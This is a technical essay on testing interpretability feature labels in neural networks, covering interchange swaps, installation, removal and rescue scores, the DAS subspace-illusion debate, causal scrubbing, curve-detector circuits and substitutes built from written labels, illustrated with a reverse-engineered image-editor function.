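Steering can give a feature a value it never has on ordinary text. Interchange avoids this by copying the value from a real input. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the labelled concept, records the feature's value in the first run, and writes it into the second run at the same layer and the matching token. If the value represents the concept, the model's behaviour on the second input should become more like its behaviour on the first.

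An analyst can do the same with saved memory. Suppose an image editor opens two BMP files, one 4 pixels wide and the other 5, both 10 pixels high. `sub_401580` stores a row size of 12 for the narrower picture and 16 for the wider one, so the editor later saves 120 and 160 bytes of pixels, respectively. The analyst pauses the run with the wider picture and replaces the stored 16 with the 12 from the other run. If the editor then saves 120 bytes, the row size accounts for the whole difference. If it still saves 160, the saving code probably recalculates the row size from the width.

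The copied value occurs in ordinary runs, but the resulting record combines a width of 5 with a row size of 12, which no ordinary run does. Swaps in a neural network have the same problem, and most of the disagreement about what they show stems from this.

### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use swaps to separate two questions. Sufficiency is about whether a feature's natural value is enough to produce a behaviour. Use is about whether the model's own computation depends on the feature. Each pair of inputs has a target, which shows the behaviour, and a comparison, which shows less of it. The formulas use averages over many pairs:

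natural difference = target − comparison

installation = (comparison with the target's value − comparison) / natural difference

removal = (target − target with the comparison's value) / natural difference

rescue = (damaged run with the value restored − damaged run) / (target − damaged run)

In the damaged run, the researcher has altered an earlier part of the model, changing both the feature and the behaviour. Rescue measures how much of the lost behaviour returns when the researcher restores the feature's natural value but leaves the damage in place.

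The study's most successful case tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, which should score "is" above "are" after "The nurse" and below it after "The nurses". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) had already linked a number of SAE features to this behaviour, and Che and Li swapped 147 of them together, across six layers. They measured the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's score, which averaged 4.10 after singular nouns and −3.21 after plural nouns, a natural difference of 7.32.

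Installing the singular values after plural nouns raised the average from −3.21 to 3.71, which is 0.95 of the natural difference. Installing the plural values after singular nouns lowered it from 4.10 to −2.85, so removal is also 0.95 of that difference. In the rescue test, altering 60 features of the input tokens lowered the average from 4.10 to 2.89. Restoring the 147 later features brought it back to 3.95, which recovered 0.88 of the drop. Random sets of features that matched the 147 in number and firing rate moved the score by only 0.28 to 0.65.

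Installation measures sufficiency, while removal and rescue both measure use. Two measures of use are needed because each can miss a role that the other detects. For example, if either of two switches can set off an alarm, turning one off changes nothing while the other is on, so removal misses that switch's role. But if damage has turned both off, turning one back on restores the alarm, so rescue detects the role. If the alarm needs both switches, removal detects the role and rescue misses it. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the removal and rescue scores as the strength of use.

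### The unknown-entity feature

Their main test was on two SAE features that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had described in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). That team asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature fired more on known entities and the other on unknown ones.

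Che and Li first confirmed the trigger claim on 800 entities, using the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. The known-entity feature ranked a random known entity and a random unknown one in the right order about 87 percent of the time, and the unknown-entity feature about 75 percent.

They also reproduced the steering result. They added the unknown-entity feature's decoder vector, scaled to about twice the length of the residual stream, from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. Across 400 questions about unknown entities, "I don't know" answers, including those that declined or said the entity doesn't exist, rose from 33 to 79 percent, an increase of 46 points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). A language model sorted the answers and agreed well with human raters. The original paper's keyword search would have put the steered figure at 92 percent.

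The steering pushed the feature to 117.8 at the entity's last token, but its highest value on the test questions without steering was 31.7. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that the feature makes the model admit ignorance. So in a separate test on another 400 questions, Che and Li changed the feature at that token only, and compared the extreme value with one near the top of the natural range.

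| Value at the entity's last token | "I don't know" answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% | – |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile | 38.5% | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 |

The extreme value added 10.5 points more than the natural one (6.4 to 14.6). But its effect was only 12 points at one token, compared with 46 when the researchers also steered the tokens after it. Much of the published effect therefore seems to depend on those later tokens.

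The swap test matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 questions of the same type about unknown ones. Before any values were swapped, the model gave "I don't know" answers to 45 of the first set and 86 of the second, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into the questions about known entities changed thirteen answers to "I don't know" and eight the other way. The net gain of five answers is 3.4 percentage points, or 12% of the original difference.

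With so few changes, the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34. The feature may have no effect, or it may account for up to a third of the difference, but it is very unlikely to account for most of it. Removal gave 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29). The known-entity feature scored 0.05 for installation (−0.15 to 0.24) and 0.20 for removal (0.00 to 0.39). Che and Li didn't run the rescue test on either feature, so if one of them has a backup elsewhere in the model, these results could understate how much the model uses it.

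Another of their experiments tested the known-entity feature more precisely. A model may answer correctly about an entity under one name but not another, as with the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8). Copying the whole residual stream from the common-name run into the rare-name run, at the same layer and token, raised it nearly as much, by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6), so the information that improved accuracy was elsewhere in the residual stream.

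"Unknown entity" can still be a fair description of when the first feature fires, but these results count against the stronger claim that this feature alone, at its natural values, makes the model say it doesn't know.

The method can detect real effects. To test this, Che and Li took a direction linked to refusing instructions and set it, at one token, to its average value on prompts the model refuses. Refusals rose by 29 points (18 to 39). But setting it to its average on prompts the model answers lowered refusals by only 6 points (2 to 11), while erasing the direction from every layer and token lowered them by 45 (35 to 55). A swap at one token can miss most of a feature's effect if the model stores the same information in many places.

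### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

The results may be weak because the SAE split the concept badly, rather than because the model has no internal signal for it. Che and Li therefore computed a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown entities in each of two models and ran the same tests on these directions. The table shows the results for everything they swapped, with 95% intervals in brackets.

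| What they swapped | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features (147) | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Llama direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Gemma unknown-entity feature | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not tested |
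| Gemma known-entity feature | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not tested |

In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction's value raised the number of "I don't know" answers from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 for unknown entities. Removing the value from the unknown entities lowered that count only to 287. In Gemma, removing the value had the larger effect, lowering the count from 86 to 61 out of 148, while installing it raised the count only from 45 to 56.

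Gemma's results look like the alarm that needs both switches, since installation and rescue are low and removal is fairly high. Llama's look like the alarm with a backup switch, except that rescue was only 0.26 when it should have been high. That score comes from recovering 13 of the 50 answers that the damage had changed. Later layers may also have compensated for the edits, as they do after an ablation, which would make the effects of removal and rescue look weaker than they are. Either way, a researcher who had run only installation would have called the Llama direction a success and the Gemma direction a near failure.

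The agreement features set a high standard, but the comparison is uneven. It puts 147 features across six layers against one feature or direction at one layer. The agreement sentences differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, while two matched entities differ in everything else about them. Che and Li made the test harder in one respect by writing new nouns, because 113 of the 120 rows in the published test set repeated material from the set Marks and colleagues had used to label the features.

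### Writing the value in

The model doesn't store an SAE feature's value separately, so a researcher can't copy it directly from one input to another. The researcher has to change the residual stream until the encoder outputs the desired value, and there are many ways to do that.

The toy feature has encoder weights (0.5, 0, 1), bias −1.5 and decoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). In the stream (2, −1, 3) its activation is 2.5. To copy in a value of 4 from another input, a researcher might add 1.5 times the decoder vector, which gives (2.9, −1, 4.2). The activation is then 4.15 instead of 4, because the encoder weights and the decoder vector don't match exactly. The mismatch was much larger for Gemma's unknown-entity feature. Each unit added along the decoder vector raised the activation by only about 0.28, so Che and Li had to add about 3.5 times the change they wanted.

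The experiment used two methods to set the values of the 147 agreement features. The first, which produced the results above, adds the changes along the decoder vectors. The second searches for a change to the stream that makes the encoder give the requested values almost exactly. The second method matched those values several orders of magnitude more closely, and both methods produced the right verb on about 99 percent of pairs. But installation fell from 0.95 with the first method to 0.80 with the second, and rescue fell from 0.88 to 0.56. Removal hardly changed (0.98).

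The reason is that later layers read the residual stream, not the output of the SAE's encoder. An edit can make the encoder output exactly the intended feature values and still leave the stream less like the one the other input would have produced. A score of 0.95 therefore depends on both the features and the method used to write their values into the stream.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

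Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this kind of mismatch is hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each number came from a natural state. The researchers also measured real models and found that several common interventions, including swaps, push the model's activity away from its ordinary states.

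Often this does no harm, because the change lies in directions that later layers ignore. It causes problems when it activates parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. In one of their examples, a small network adds up three units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. On real class A inputs, only the first or second unit fires. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class B input raised the total to 0.5, and the network chose class A as expected, but the whole 0.5 came from the third unit.

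### The subspace illusion

Che and Li chose their features before they scored the swaps. Other researchers search for whichever direction makes the swaps work, and this search can find a hidden route of this kind.

The search draws on causal abstraction, the idea that a simple program explains a network if matching changes to the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A researcher writes a simple program for the task and picks one of its variables. They run the program on one input with that variable fixed at its value from another input. Then they make the same change in the network, swapping the value along the candidate direction between the same two inputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output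 matches the program's. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to make these outputs match.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a direction can succeed for the wrong reason. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes:

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x, and it gets that value from the third number. The first number also equals x, but no later step uses it. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

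An input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third number from the input of 5 into the run on 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We can also swap along the direction that combines the first and second numbers equally. The two inputs differ along this direction because their first numbers differ by 4, and the swap splits that difference evenly, adding 2 to each number. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This output is also correct, and the direction's new value is one it really has on the input of 5. But the second number is now 2, which no input can produce, and the third number, which alone determines the output in an ordinary run, hasn't changed.

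Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on sentences that mention Mary and John and then have John give something away. The model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads in the middle layers pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

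The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each swap closed the gap between the right name's score and the wrong name's score. At 100 percent, the two scores are equal on average, and above that, the wrong name tends to score higher.

| What they swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
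|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All of the activity at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps worked about equally well. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the part that should make no difference, and swapping everything made the model slightly surer of the right name. (For the residual stream, "later weights" means those of three attention heads that the earlier research had identified as the ones that copy the name.)

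An MLP can contain many such directions. This one has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 into the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so I think this is their most convincing evidence that a swap can succeed without revealing a learned mechanism.

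### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team that developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that ordinary activity varies in directions that later weights ignore, so even a genuine direction will usually include some of that variation. A test that removes that variation could reject good explanations along with bad ones.

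Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on the third number of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the genuine one. Removing its ignored part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula assumes a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales, and they expect this to strengthen their point, but it weakens their point here. Rescaling doesn't vindicate the test either, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. A network with one output is too simple to show whether the test can distinguish the two directions.

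Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The swap in the MLP made the model choose the other name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A swap can close half the gap between two scores without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that models often split a job between several parts and that three parts with this much influence would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

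The two teams disagree less about GPT-2 than their papers' titles suggest. Both found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that changes the model's answer in 70 to 75 percent of swaps, and neither thinks the MLP stores the name's position. They disagree about what to call a direction that works through an unusual route. Wu and colleagues consider it a real fact about the network, and they point out that two different descriptions of how the toy network copies its input are equally good. Makelov and colleagues accept that a change of coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one, but their argument depends on treating parts such as MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units.

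Whether the finding is false depends on what the researcher claims. A swap that works only by activating a normally inactive part of the network still shows that changing this direction can change the answer. It doesn't support the claim that the model uses this direction to choose the name in ordinary runs, which is what a feature label usually implies. Grant and colleagues likewise argue that judging whether an unnatural state is harmful requires knowing which claim it is meant to support.

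A successful search is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a search with no limits on how it reads the network can match any network to any algorithm. DAS is limited to linear directions, which gives some protection. When Arad and colleagues compared methods for finding where Llama 3.1 8B represents the country a city is in, DAS reached an average interchange accuracy of 58 percent, and two methods with more flexibility reached 70 percent. They warn that such methods may be learning the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Selected SAE features reached 50 percent, only slightly more than the 47 percent from swapping the entire vector.

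This problem is less likely to affect Che and Li's results, because they didn't train their features to make swaps succeed and they edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. A hidden route is a poor explanation for the low scores of the entity features, since it would tend to make a swap look successful. The concern applies more to the high scores, and Che and Li acknowledge that natural values can still add up to a state that no input produces.

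### How often swaps take a hidden route

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by building hidden routes into four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. After a swap succeeded, they could switch the routes off and see whether the swap still worked.

DAS found the hidden routes easily. When the task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", between 81 and 100 percent of DAS's successes relied mainly on the hidden route, for each of three kinds of hidden route. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but between 17 and 76 percent in the larger models.

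To look for such routes in unmodified models, Liu and Chen repeat a successful swap while holding the later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the answer depended on neurons outside those ranges, much of the model's preference for it disappears. For standard swaps, this happened in at most 0.8 percent of successes. But when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons. These are only suspected cases, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may have compensated for the limits on the neurons.

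The low rate is only partly reassuring because the check misses some wrong successes. Liu and Chen also planted a fourth kind of route, in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. Their check caught 80 to 94 percent of the wrong successes through the other three kinds, but at most 2.6 percent of those through this one. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention. Measuring how far a swap moves the model's activity from its natural states can't replace the check, because on the pronoun task, swaps that worked through planted routes tended to stay closer to natural activity than genuine ones did.

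Hidden routes are much easier to find in a program than in a neural network. Suppose the image editor has a repair routine that runs only when the row size doesn't fit the width, and that changes the width to match. After the analyst copies in the 12, the editor saves 120 bytes as predicted, but only because of the repair routine, which no ordinary run uses. The analyst can find the routine by comparing a log of the instructions that ran with the log of an ordinary run. A network like GPT-2 puts every input through the same weights, so comparing logs wouldn't show any newly executed parts. The researcher has to find the unusual combination of values instead.

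## Replacing a part with what its label says it does

When researchers swap a feature's value between two inputs, the network still computes both values. In a more demanding check, they replace the part with a substitute built from its label or description and see whether the whole system still works.

An analyst could do this with `sub_401580` by giving a colleague the name `bmp_create` and the description "fills in an image record and reserves memory for the pixels". The colleague writes a new function, and the analyst runs the image editor with it in place of the old one. The description is accurate but omits padding, so the colleague might reserve 15 bytes for a row of five pixels, and the 16-byte rows from the file wouldn't fit. Most checks find mistakes in a label, but a substitute can also fail because of something missing from it, provided that the test depends on the missing detail.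 A test that used only images 4 pixels wide would miss this omission, because their 12-byte rows need no padding.

To measure how well a substitute works, a researcher needs to know how the system performs with the original part and with no part at all:

share restored = (error without the part − error with the substitute) / (error without the part − original error)

If removing the part raises the error from 3.2 to 3.6, and the substitute lowers it to 3.3, the substitute restores 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 percent, of the lost performance. The score is zero if the substitute does no better than removing the part, and negative if it does worse.

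### The evidence for curve detectors

The best-known attempt to build such a substitute by hand involved InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one of its early layers. They concluded that each detects curves facing a particular way and that together the ten cover all orientations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list seven kinds of evidence for the label "curve detector".

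| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Adjusted an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible | The image reliably contains curves |
| Dataset examples | Looked at photographs that activate the neuron | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, moderate ones from flatter or tilted curves |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with chosen angles, curvatures and backgrounds | The neuron fires only near its own angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners |
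| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that activate one neuron | It gradually stops firing as the neuron for the next angle starts |
| Implementation | Read the weights leading into the neuron | The weights contain a recognisable method for detecting curves |
| Use | Looked at what the next layer does with the neuron | It contributes to detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature |
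| Hand-written circuit | Set the weights of a new network by hand | The new neurons behave much like the originals |

Most of this evidence has an equivalent among the checks on language model features. Feature visualisation is the main exception, because nobody can adjust a word as smoothly as a pixel. The technique is useful because it keeps only what makes the neuron fire more, so a curve in the finished image can't just be something that often appears alongside the real trigger.

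Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten neurons, 3b:379. He sampled them from across its range of activations and, without seeing those activations, sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But the neuron fires on 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activate it weakly didn't look like curves to him.

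To judge how much these weak cases matter, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each firing by its strength. For example, if a neuron fires at 10 on 95 images and at 400 on five, the five strong cases are 5 percent of the firings but 68 percent of the total activation. By this measure, images hand-labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of 3b:379's activation. The researchers attribute the other 45 percent to labelling errors and noisy images. They have some evidence for this, since visualisations of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But if some of that 45 percent matters to the network, a substitute that detects only obvious curves should do worse than the original.

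### Writing the weights by hand

In programming, a clean-room reimplementation is a program rewritten from a description of the original's behaviour, without copying its code. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this for the curve detectors. They wrote a small program that sets the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 parameters, based on their account of how the trained network works.

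According to this account, the first layer detects edges at different angles. The next layers combine edges into lines, and lines into small curves. A full curve detector has positive weights from lines and small curves that lie along the arc it detects. For instance, a neuron for an upward arc responds to a rising line on the left, a small arc at the top and a falling line on the right.

The researchers drew curves with a range of radii and orientations and found that the hand-built and trained neurons responded similarly. However, the hand-built neurons didn't handle colour and texture as well. This failure is useful because it shows that hand-written weights can fail to fully reproduce a property that was described correctly. Cammarata and colleagues had already found that the trained neurons respond to curves of almost any colour or texture.

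Comparing the hand-built neurons' responses to drawn curves with those of the originals tests the substitute on its own, as does comparing a malware function's output with that of public Blowfish code. The curve comparison doesn't show how much of InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs the hand-built neurons would restore, and photographs have much more colour and texture than drawings.

Curve detectors were also an unusually easy case. They are only a few layers from the pixels, so the researchers could follow every chain of neurons back to the image. They could also draw as many curves as they liked, with the exact radius and angle of each one known. No formula similarly generates every text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The ten neurons are rotated copies of roughly the same design, as are many of the neurons that feed into them, which reduced what the researchers had to explain by a factor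 of about 50. Single neurons in this layer already had a clear meaning, so the researchers didn't need an SAE, which could have introduced errors.

Even so, the job took months instead of the week they had expected. Nobody could do that for millions of features, so researchers have tried using a language model as the substitute.

### Predicting activations from a written label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) produced the GPT-4 labels that Huang and colleagues later tested. Its usual score measured how well GPT-4's predictions from a label matched the neuron's real activations. A stricter test put those predictions into GPT-2 XL in place of the real activations. Bau Lab's teaching notes, *Automated Interpretability*, call this test, ablation scoring, the gold standard of the two. The ablation score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,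 which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they're identical.

A label can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose GPT-4 predicts a neuron's activation correctly except on question marks, where the rest of the model relies heavily on that neuron. If question marks are rare, the predictions will match the real activations well overall, but replacing the real activations with them will make the model perform much worse.

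OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Huang and colleagues intervened on the neurons with the most confident labels and found little to no evidence that those neurons had the effects their labels implied. Vision researchers had the same problem. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used SigLIP, a model that rates how well a piece of text matches an image, to predict the activations of vision neurons from their labels. Labels from earlier methods did badly, and new labels that combine several concepts with different weights got more than three times the ablation score, partly because a single neuron often has several roles.

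These tests replace one neuron at a time, so other neurons can hide a mistake. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace all the features in one layer at once. They trained a transcoder on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The transcoder has 32,768 features, 32 of which are active at any token. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature based on texts that activate it.

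Llama 3 8B then replaced the transcoder's encoder. For each feature, it received the label and a passage of text, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Llama gave it, so a 70 percent chance of 0 and a 30 percent chance of 5 counts as 1.5. The transcoder's decoder turned the results into a vector, which went back into Pythia. Testing 10,000 passages on one layer of this small model took about 327 million ratings.

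Llama's ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them. For each feature, they kept the order of the ratings but replaced the values with ones that follow the distribution of the feature's real activations. An average feature is active on about one token in a thousand. If Llama rates such a feature on 10,000 passages, the ten highest ratings become positive activations and the rest become zero.

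Pythia's original prediction error on these passages averaged 3.19. To show how much each substitute raised this error, Paulo and Belrose compared the results with those from copies of Pythia saved earlier in training.

| What replaced the MLP | Share of training after which Pythia was about as good |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with rescaled predictions | 10–15% |
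| Nothing (the output set to zero) | About the same as with rescaled predictions |
| Transcoder with unscaled predictions | Hardly any |

The labels therefore restored almost none of the performance lost by removing the MLP. When predictions were used for only some features, picking those with the best-scoring labels helped, but picking them at random was worse than setting the output to zero. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results.

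Paulo and Belrose mainly blame labels that are too vague about when a feature should be off. When a feature was inactive, Llama predicted this correctly about 80 percent of the time on average. At any token, 32 features should be active and 32,736 inactive, so getting 20 percent of the inactive ones wrong turns on about 6,500 features that should be off. Even at 99 percent accuracy, false activations would outnumber real ones ten to one. Rescaling removes most of the false activations, but it removes many correct ones too.

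Paulo and Belrose got one better result when they rescaled the predictions to match the real activations on the test passages themselves. The substitute then beat setting the output to zero, but this rescaling gave it information about those activations that a label can't provide. They expect that rescaling with 100,000 passages would come close to this result, but it would have cost too much to try.

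All of these substitutes relied on more than the labels, since the rescaling used the features' real activation rates and the decoder vectors came from the trained transcoder. Their failure despite this help is strong evidence that the labels were inadequate for Llama to use, although a better reader might have got more out of them. Even if the substitutes had worked, a label could still have been completely wrong about what its feature does to the output, because the method keeps the same decoder and tests only whether the label predicts when the feature fires.

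### Swapping what shouldn't matter

An explanation of a network's behaviour usually involves several parts and the links between them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the whole explanation at once, using the network's own values on other inputs instead of building a substitute for any part. If two inputs match in the respect that a part's label mentions, the part's value on one should work just as well on the other.

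This reverses interchange, because the inputs share the labelled concept and may differ in everything else, and the output should stay the same.

A simplified version of Redwood's own example has a network that takes three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is above 3. The researcher's explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and a final part answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C is supposed to be irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the explanation permits these swaps:

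| Part | Proposed label | Where its value may come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number is above 3 | Any input with a first number above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| B | Second number is above 3 | Any input with a second number above 3 | (1, 9, 2) |
| C | Irrelevant | Any input | (0, 2, 8) |

The researcher makes all three swaps in the same run, so the final part gets its values from three different inputs, none of which is (5, 6, 7). If the explanation is right, the network still outputs yes.

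Now suppose the researcher has labelled A "first number is odd". On the input (5, 1, 2), the correct answer is yes. Under the new label, the researcher can replace A's value with its value on (1, 0, 4), since 1 is also odd. But A checks whether the first number is above 3, so its value switches from on to off. B is also off, so the network answers no.

We can work out how often this happens. Suppose the first number is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, and the second is never above 3, so the answer depends on A alone. Of the ten digits, 60 percent are above 3, and the share is the same among odd digits and among even ones. A swap leaves the answer correct only if both first numbers are above 3 or neither is:

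share correct = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Without swaps the network was always right, so the test clearly exposes the wrong label.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers thought that three attention heads were important, with two checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When they added an account of how the first two heads make their checks, the scrubbed network kept 88 percent of its performance. With an account of the third head instead, it kept 84 percent, and with both, 72 percent. Zero on this scale means doing no better than with randomly shuffled answers. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, and the full version combined values from up to 51 inputs in one run.

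They also tested a popular explanation of induction, a language model's ability to continue a sequence it has seen before. If "Wei Chen" appears early in a text, the model can predict "Chen" the next time it reaches "Wei". In this explanation, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head looks for a token marked "Wei" and copies it. The explanation preserved only 35 percent of a two-layer model's performance. They then revised it so that the later head compares three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other routes for information, which raised the figure to 86 percent. The simple explanation had described a real mechanism but left out much of what made it work. Because they used the score to decide what to add, the 86 percent is weaker evidence than it would be for an explanation fixed in advance.

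It's hard to know how good 86 percent is. A few months later, one of the method's developers wrote that he was confused about what the numbers mean. He said explanations with such low scores might be good enough or might be "so wrong as to be basically useless". The results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Other people have had more success on tiny networks. One found that a published explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well.

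Causal scrubbing can also give a bad explanation too high a score. Suppose a model follows a rule that is usually right, such as repeating the most recent name in the text, and other parts of the model weaken the rule's effect, which helps when the rule is wrong. If the researcher tests only texts where the rule is right, those other parts make the model perform worse. An explanation that ignores them lets the researcher replace their values at random, which may improve the model's performance and make up for something else the explanation missed.

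### What a working substitute leaves undecided

If no test input distinguishes "Golden Gate Bridge" from "the phrase Golden Gate", the two labels produce identical substitutes. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation, because both labels would permit the same swaps.

Neuron 4a:406 in a vision model is a real example of this ambiguity. It is in the layer after the curve detectors and appears to detect upward-facing curves, with some puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fires on the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Someone who tested it only with single drawn curves might build a curve detector that matches it well. Cammarata and colleagues think it's better described as a detector for tilted circles, but they say this is a judgement call.

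A substitute can also be accurate for each part and still divide the network in the wrong places. The ten curve neurons leave some gaps between the angles they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the same early layers and found features that fill many of these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the SAE features each capture part of a single variable, the curve's orientation. In a model trained for that paper, where each feature can span several directions, one feature responded to curves at every angle. The label "curve at 40 degrees" might therefore correctly predict when a neuron fires but miss the variable it belongs to. Similarly, "the hour is 3" might correctly describe one of 12 variables that together store the time, but a programmer would also want to know that they represent a single variable, `hour`.

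Another risk is that the substitute gets the right answers differently from the part it replaces, like the unfaithful circuits mentioned earlier. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that such circuits could behave very differently from the full model when inputs differed slightly from those used to extract them.

In a program, a replacement function can work perfectly even when the label it was based on is wrong. Suppose an analyst studying an image editor labels `sub_401580` as `sensor_grid_init` and describes it as setting up a table of three-byte sensor readings, with each row padded to a multiple of four bytes. A colleague who has never seen the original writes a function from that description. The new function calculates the same row size, reserves the same amount of memory and fills in the same record, so the editor opens and saves every picture correctly.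 The substitution confirms everything in the description about sizes and padding, but it doesn't show that the table holds sensor readings. The analyst can discover that it holds pixels only by examining the callers that fill it.

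## What evidence would make a feature label as trustworthy as a function name

No single check can confirm a feature label. Which combination of checks would be enough depends on how trustworthy function names are, and names that analysts have only partly checked are often wrong.

### How often function names are right

In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues watched 48 reverse engineers, half experts and half novices, work for a total of 109 hours. Each participant studied two programs of 26 functions: a server with its own protocol and an encrypted file manager. For one program, chosen at random, they could ask a language model to summarise functions or suggest names.

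The researchers compared the new names with the original ones. They counted a name as correct if it had the same meaning, so `handle_connection` was close enough to `handle_request`.

| Kind of function | Functions | Correct names from people | Correct names from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding | 13 | 66% | 85% |
| All others | 37 | 65% | 57% |

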